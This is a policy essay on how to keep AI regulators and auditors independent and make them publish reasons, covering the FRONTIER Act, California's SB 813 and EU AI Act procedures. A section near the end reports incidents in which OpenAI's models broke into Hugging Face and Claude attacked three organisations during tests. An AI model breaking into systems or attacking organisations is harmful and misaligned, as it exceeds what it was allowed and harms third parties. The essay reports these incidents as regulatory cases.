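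The board survived because of a Senate rule unrelated to auditing. Senators were using a special procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, and only measures that mainly concern the budget qualify. In June the Senate's parliamentarian advised that the section on the board did not qualify, and the Senate dropped it.

The SEC then used its existing powers. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July, reportedly at the request of the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins. The SEC also has to approve the board's budget, which fell from about $400 million in 2025 to $362 million in 2026. A levy therefore only partly protects an auditor if political appointees decide how much the auditor may spend. An AI law could set the levy by a formula, such as a fixed share of developers' spending on AI, so that the total needs no annual approval.

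### Who would control the Under Secretary

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill sets no qualifications, no term and no limit on dismissal, and it doesn't require Senate confirmation. The director of NIST, who is also an under secretary in the Commerce Department, does need Senate confirmation. The federal law that limits how long acting officials can serve generally covers only posts that require Senate confirmation, so an acting Under Secretary for AI Security could stay indefinitely.

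The Secretary would also decide alone whether to issue an emergency order against a dangerous model. The bill requires him to consult the Under Secretary but says he doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. There is a good argument for this, since halting a major product is a political decision for which someone senior should answer. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish the Under Secretary's advice, so the public might never learn that he had rejected it.

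Congress probably can't fix this by protecting the Under Secretary from dismissal. An official appointed by a department head is usually an "inferior officer", and the Congressional Research Service says the Court has not settled how far Congress may limit the removal of such officers. But before the June ruling, the Court had accepted such limits only for those with narrow duties and no role in making policy, whereas the Under Secretary would write the rules for the whole industry.

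The bill's licensing rules require a verifier to be independent of the AI industry, but not of the government. Suppose an official hints that a verifier could lose its licence unless it goes easier on a favoured developer, and the verifier complies. The verifier would have broken its duty to report accurately, but the official would have broken no rule in the bill's licensing sections. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. A legal requirement to publish that advice would make it harder for an official to punish a verifier for political reasons.

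GAO's yearly report on verifiers has the same gap, because it would consider only their independence from the AI industry. Congress should require the report to cover their independence from the government too. It should also give GAO the right to read verifiers' files, which the bill's section on the report does not do. Neither change would conflict with the June ruling, since GAO would only be informing Congress.

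### California's dropped commission

The limits on protecting federal officials don't apply to the states, so California could have created an AI commission whose members the governor could not dismiss at will. Earlier versions of SB 813 would have set up a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed it, along with instructions for the state to develop safety standards, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The bill gave the job of approving verifiers to the Government Operations Agency, whose secretary the governor appoints and can dismiss.

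The Alliance welcomed the change in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. The letter doesn't show that industry pressure caused the change, and legislators may instead have wanted to avoid the cost of a new body. The commission's independence would have depended on who chose its members and how easily they could be removed.

Still, the governor now has more influence over the scheme than a well-designed commission would have allowed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, but his successor will take office in January 2027 and control the agency while it writes the criteria for verifiers, due a year later. A governor who disliked the scheme could appoint a secretary who designated no verifiers. The legislature could reduce that risk by giving the agency a deadline for deciding each application and letting rejected applicants appeal to an independent panel.

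### The democratic objection

The main objection to protecting officials from politicians is that voters can't remove them. In the June ruling, Roberts argued that when the president controls every agency, the public knows "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that independent agencies are still subject to politics because they become more dependent on Congress. GAO's budget fight gives his second point some support.

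Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, replied that the Constitution does not specifically address removing officials and that independent agencies date back to 1887. *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, warns that the ruling will give the president more unchecked power. Neither reply explains how voters would correct an independent regulator that made bad decisions.

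The EU's Court of Justice addressed that question more directly in a 2010 ruling. Germany had argued that democracy required its government to supervise the authorities that enforce data protection law. The Court answered that parliament or the government can still appoint the heads of these authorities, that parliament defines their powers and can require them to report to it, and that judges can overturn their decisions. Voters therefore keep some control over an independent authority, though using it takes longer.

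The objection is also weaker for auditors than for regulators, because auditors report what companies have done rather than decide what they may do. If a minister can suppress a report that a model is dangerous, voters can't judge whether the minister was right to allow the model. An independent auditor gives voters the report and leaves the decision with a minister they can vote out.

The distinction is less clear under the FRONTIER Act, because verifiers would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. That is partly a moral judgment, and experts have no special right to make it for everyone else. Elected politicians could set the acceptable level of risk in advance, in public and for all developers, and leave the independent body to report whether each developer stays within it.

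## Requiring regulators to give and publish reasons

Some decisions about frontier models will stay with politicians or with officials they can dismiss. A law can still make those decisions harder to sway through commercial or political pressure by requiring a reasoned decision, which is an official decision issued with a written statement of the facts and reasons behind it.

Suppose an official restricts a model because tests show it can help people attack power grids. A week later, a minister who is friendly with the developer asks her to lift the restriction. If the law doesn't require reasons, she can do so with a one-line notice, and outsiders can't tell whether the model became safer or the minister got his way. If she has to publish reasons, she must explain what has changed. When nothing has, she must invent a fact, give a reason that looks weak beside her earlier one, or tell the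 minister that she can't justify the reversal in writing. The last option lets her refuse without accusing him of anything. A court can also compare her published reasons with the evidence.

When the Commerce Department lifted its June restriction on Anthropic's models, Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. He may well have been right, but readers can't tell from his statement what had changed since the department imposed the restriction.

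Having to give reasons doesn't always improve a decision. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of experiments, found that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants tend to adopt its view, and people who have already decided put their effort into defending the decision. A commerce secretary usually knows what the president wants, so the secretary's reasons need other readers too, such as judges. The secretary should also have to write them before acting whenever there is time.

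### What a sufficient statement contains

A useful statement of reasons is specific enough that a reader can tell if it is wrong. The table uses the example of an invented order against a model that writes code for cyberattacks. The last column refers to final emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Part | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check | Required by the FRONTIER Act? |
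|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found | The model poses serious risks | The model wrote working attack code in 14 of 200 tests | Yes |
| Evidence relied on | All available information | The verifier's tests of 3 March, which department staff repeated on 5 March | Only if the Secretary has published methods for a technical assessment |
| Rule applied | The public interest | The legal definition of imminent catastrophic risk, and why these results meet it | Yes, as part of the "principal reasons" |
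| Objections answered | The Secretary considered the developer's views | The developer says a new filter solves the problem, but it stopped only 9 of the 14 attacks | No |
| Dissent noted | Nothing | The Under Secretary advised restricting new customers only; the Secretary explains why he went further | No |

The Secretary can easily avoid the bill's condition on evidence. He must prepare a technical assessment only if he has published methods relevant to the question, and the bill never requires him to publish any.

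The two missing parts would do the most to expose political pressure. An accurate statement can still leave out that the government's own experts disagreed. However, advisers may write less frankly if they expect the public to read their advice. The law could limit this effect by requiring publication of only the adviser's final recommendation and main reason, and keeping drafts and emails private.

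### An emergency order, day by day

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. To keep the suspension or restriction in place, the Secretary would have to replace that order with a final one that includes a written statement of its factual basis and the principal reasons for it.

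Before a provisional order, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must explain why in writing.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once and states its preliminary basis |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order and its basis to four congressional committees |
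| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule on that request |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires unless the Secretary has renewed it |
| 225 | The first renewal expires; another needs new findings |

A developer can shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing early. If it requests one on day 1 and gets a ruling on day 20, the order ends by day 27 unless a final order replaces it. The Secretary gains nothing by delaying the hearing, because he can't issue a final order until he has ruled, and the provisional order expires on day 45 anyway.

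At the hearing, the official must show the developer all the information he relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But he chooses the hearing officer, so his department judges its own work.

Every order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must lift the order when the developer meets those conditions or the danger passes. This makes it harder to use an order as leverage. A government that restricted a model over a faulty filter couldn't openly keep the restriction until the developer made an unrelated concession. But the government could still write conditions so vague that only the Secretary could say whether the developer had met them.

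The bill's definitions also make an order easy to justify. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of a catastrophe. Read literally, these definitions require only that the chance exist today, even if the catastrophe would be years away. Many frontier models might meet that test, so a Secretary could write plausible reasons for restricting a company he disliked and leaving a similar one alone. Requiring him to explain why he treated similar models differently would help.

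### Which decisions the public would see

The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. He doesn't have to publish provisional orders, rulings on hearings or refusals to lift an order.

The government could therefore halt a model for 45 days without telling the public. The developer could announce the order, but might keep quiet in the hope of gentler treatment. A Secretary who rescinds a provisional order must publish his reasons, even if it was due to expire the next day. If he wanted to drop a case without public explanation, he could let the order expire and tell only the congressional committees why, within seven days.

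Some delay in publication may be justified, since describing a flaw before the developer fixes it could help attackers. But in most cases the Secretary could safely publish the developer's name, the date and the general nature of the restriction, which customers would often notice anyway.

In published documents, the Secretary may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but he must describe and justify each redaction. The bill has a procedure for challenging redactions in verifiers' reports but not for challenging the Secretary's. Verifiers' reports and supporting material are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so a journalist could read that an order was based on a verifier's test but couldn't use such a request to obtain the test.

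### The only legal route, even for the President

These rules would achieve little if the government could restrict a model under another law that didn't require reasons. The bill therefore makes its emergency procedure "the exclusive means" of restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision binds "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States, including the President". A restriction that bypassed the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

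If the bill had been law in June and the export-control directive against Anthropic had rested on imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Department would have had to state its basis for the directive and inform Congress within three days. It could have kept the restriction beyond day 45 only by completing the later steps.

However, the clause depends on the government's reason for acting, and officials could say they were restricting a model to prevent spying or to protect foreign policy. The bill covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that the official reason was false. But the developer would need evidence of what officials really thought. A president might also claim that his constitutional powers override the clause, though that argument would be hard to win. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from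 seizing steel mills, and several justices stressed that Congress had provided other ways to handle the dispute.

The clause also protects developers more than the public, because it limits how a president can restrict a model but does not stop him from telling the Secretary to take no action against a dangerous one.

### What an American court would check

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise. The court may overturn an order that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful, which is the usual American test for official decisions.

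Under this test, courts mainly examine how an agency connected its evidence to its conclusion. In 1981, the Reagan administration's highway safety agency cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm* (1983) that the cancellation was arbitrary. The agency had not explained why it didn't just require airbags. Courts also judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later.

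An official can fail the test by giving a false reason. In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The record showed that he had wanted the question much earlier and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. In 2019, the Supreme Court called his explanation contrived and sent the decision back, and the administration dropped the question. The challengers had unusually good evidence, though. Courts normally look only at the agency's official record, which may not mention political pressure such as a phone call from the White House.

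The test is much less effective against a bad decision that the agency explains competently. Judges don't ask whether they would have decided the same way, and the Supreme Court has told them to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A prediction about what an AI model might do would probably qualify.

The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order exists, except for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary never issues a final order, no court may ever examine his reasons for the provisional one. He can't issue another provisional order over similar conduct unless the facts are materially different, but the same bar seems to let him decide whether they are. Congress could allow a quick, narrow review of whether he had any real evidence, while leaving the order in force.

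### European rights to reasons and a hearing

The EU's treaties require its institutions to state reasons for their legal acts. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives people the right to see their own file and to be heard before an institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them. EU courts can annul a decision because its reasons are inadequate, even if the decision might have been correct.

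The AI Act adds more specific rights. Its text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives developers of general-purpose models the same procedural rights that companies have under the EU's product-safety checks. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) sets out those rights. A decision must state "the exact grounds on which it is based" and tell the company how and by when it can challenge it. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the decision is made. In an emergency, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. These rights apply, for example, when the Commission asks a developer to take steps to comply with the Act, as the European Commission's *Article 93* allows.

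Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* gives the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing and limits the reply to 50 pages, excluding evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date the regulation enters into force.

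The draft allowed 14 days. CCIA Europe (2026), an industry association, called that disproportionately short and asked for at least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. It also complained that developers couldn't formally object to the outside experts the Commission appoints. The final version lets developers submit reasoned concerns about those experts.

The Commission also kept its power to order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the EU market, before opening formal proceedings. CCIA Europe wanted this power removed. The provision mentions neither a hearing nor an expiry date, so a developer would have to rely on the general right to a prompt hearing and review afterwards. In these respects, the European power is looser than the American provisional order. But the Commission needs initial evidence that the developer broke the AI Act, and the developer could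 go to court at once.

European judges also have more power over fines than American judges would have over emergency orders. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The power to increase fines is unlikely to correct political favouritism, however, because a developer that received a suspiciously small fine has no reason to appeal.

The European rules would also reveal little about political pressure inside the Commission. A developer accused of breaking the Act can see the documents cited against it, and its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the file without redactions. But internal Commission documents stay confidential, so a message from the trade commissioner asking for a delay would normally remain secret. The Commission's regulation also doesn't expressly require publication of the final decision, although it lets the Commission ask companies to mark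 secrets in its decisions, which suggests that the Commission expects to publish some of them. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the Commission to publish its main decisions about online platforms.

### The expected cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon use these procedures for the first time. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic later said that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the EU's AI Office was looking into both companies and that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covered the incidents.

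As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. The legal dispute concerns an exemption for research, because both companies' models were being tested when the incidents occurred. The sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

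If the Commission opens proceedings and later finds no grounds for a fine or other penalty decision, it must close them with a formal decision. If it never opens them, the new rules don't require it to explain why. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years.

The Commission might drop the matter because its lawyers conclude that the research exemption applies, or because it fears a trade dispute with the United States. Without published reasons, outsiders couldn't know which. A short explanation would also help other developers, who need to know whether the Act covers their own tests.

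### When reasons are empty, dangerous or slow

Officials can satisfy a duty to give reasons with stock phrases. A department that issues many orders will probably reuse paragraphs, and its lawyers will remove anything a court could attack. Judges can limit this by rejecting poorly reasoned decisions, as the EU's Court of Justice did in a 1991 case about a Commission decision on a university's electron microscope. The Commission had also relied on a group of experts without making sure that they knew enough about the technology. But a court acts only if someone sues, so the law should also specify what the statement of reasons must contain. Officials will find it harder to rely on stock phrases if they must state the number of tests, who ran them and which result would have changed the decision.

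More detailed reasons also give a rich developer more to attack in court, which may make officials timid. The deferential American test reduces this risk, and so does keeping the regulator's order in force during the lawsuit.

Publishing reasons can also help attackers, for example if an order explained exactly how users got past a model's safeguards. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary send Congress a classified annex, while the rest of the document stays unclassified as far as practicable. Congressional committees can then compare the public reasons with the classified evidence. They may not check carefully if the president's party controls them, so it would be safer to give the Government Accountability Office the annex too.

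If publishing the technical reasons would be dangerous only until the developer fixes a flaw, the Secretary could publish a short statement at once and the technical reasons after the fix. The bill sets no date for reconsidering a redaction, so a paragraph removed to protect a filter in 2027 could stay secret long after the developer had retired the model. A yearly review would solve this if redacted text became public unless the Secretary gave a new reason to withhold it. Some details, such as those that would help someone make a biological weapon, should stay secret indefinitely.

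In an emergency, such as a model attacking hospitals, officials may not have time to write full reasons and should not delay action to do so. The two-stage American order handles this well, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary basis, which an official could write in a page. The full reasons come later, when the Secretary wants to keep the restriction. European product-safety law similarly allows a hearing to be held after an urgent measure.

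The 45-day limit keeps the exception from becoming permanent, but it could also end a justified order too soon. Investigating a complicated model might take three months, in which case the Secretary would have to either issue a final order on incomplete evidence or let the model return. He could state openly what he still didn't know, and a court should accept that if the danger is serious enough.

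### Other decisions that need reasons

An official under pressure to protect a company is more likely to do nothing than to issue an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has no deadline for responding when a verifier warns him of an imminent catastrophic risk. If he takes no action, he doesn't have to explain himself to the verifier, Congress or the public.

American courts probably would not fill this gap. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, partly because agencies must choose how to use limited staff. That argument is weak when a licensed expert has warned of a possible catastrophe. Congress could give the Secretary seven days to either issue an order or send a written refusal to the committees that receive orders. The refusal could stay confidential at first if it described an unfixed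 flaw.

Several other decisions in the bill could hide favouritism or punishment.

| Decision | What the bill requires | What it should add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering an extra assessment of a developer | The Under Secretary must consider it necessary for a listed purpose | Written reasons, so that repeated orders against one company stand out |
| Granting a verifier's licence | Findings on the applicant's independence and plan | Publication of the findings |
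| Refusing or revoking a licence | Findings that the law makes grounds for revocation; no stated form for refusals | Reasons that answer the applicant and any expert panel that disagreed |
| Ruling on a disputed redaction | A decision within 30 days | A published explanation that doesn't reveal the secret |
| Refusing to lift an emergency order | Written reasons for the developer | A public version |

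General American administrative law already covers part of this. Agencies must usually give at least a brief reason when they reject a written application, and must normally warn a licence holder in writing before revoking its licence. They must also explain new regulations after inviting public comments, and the bill applies that rule to every regulation made under it.

Licence grants need more attention, because the successful applicant won't complain. If the Under Secretary licensed a weak verifier to please a developer, a rejected competitor might be the only one to object, and it might not know why the other firm had succeeded. Published findings would let the competitor compare the two applications, and would make it easier to see whether the Under Secretary had applied the independence test consistently.
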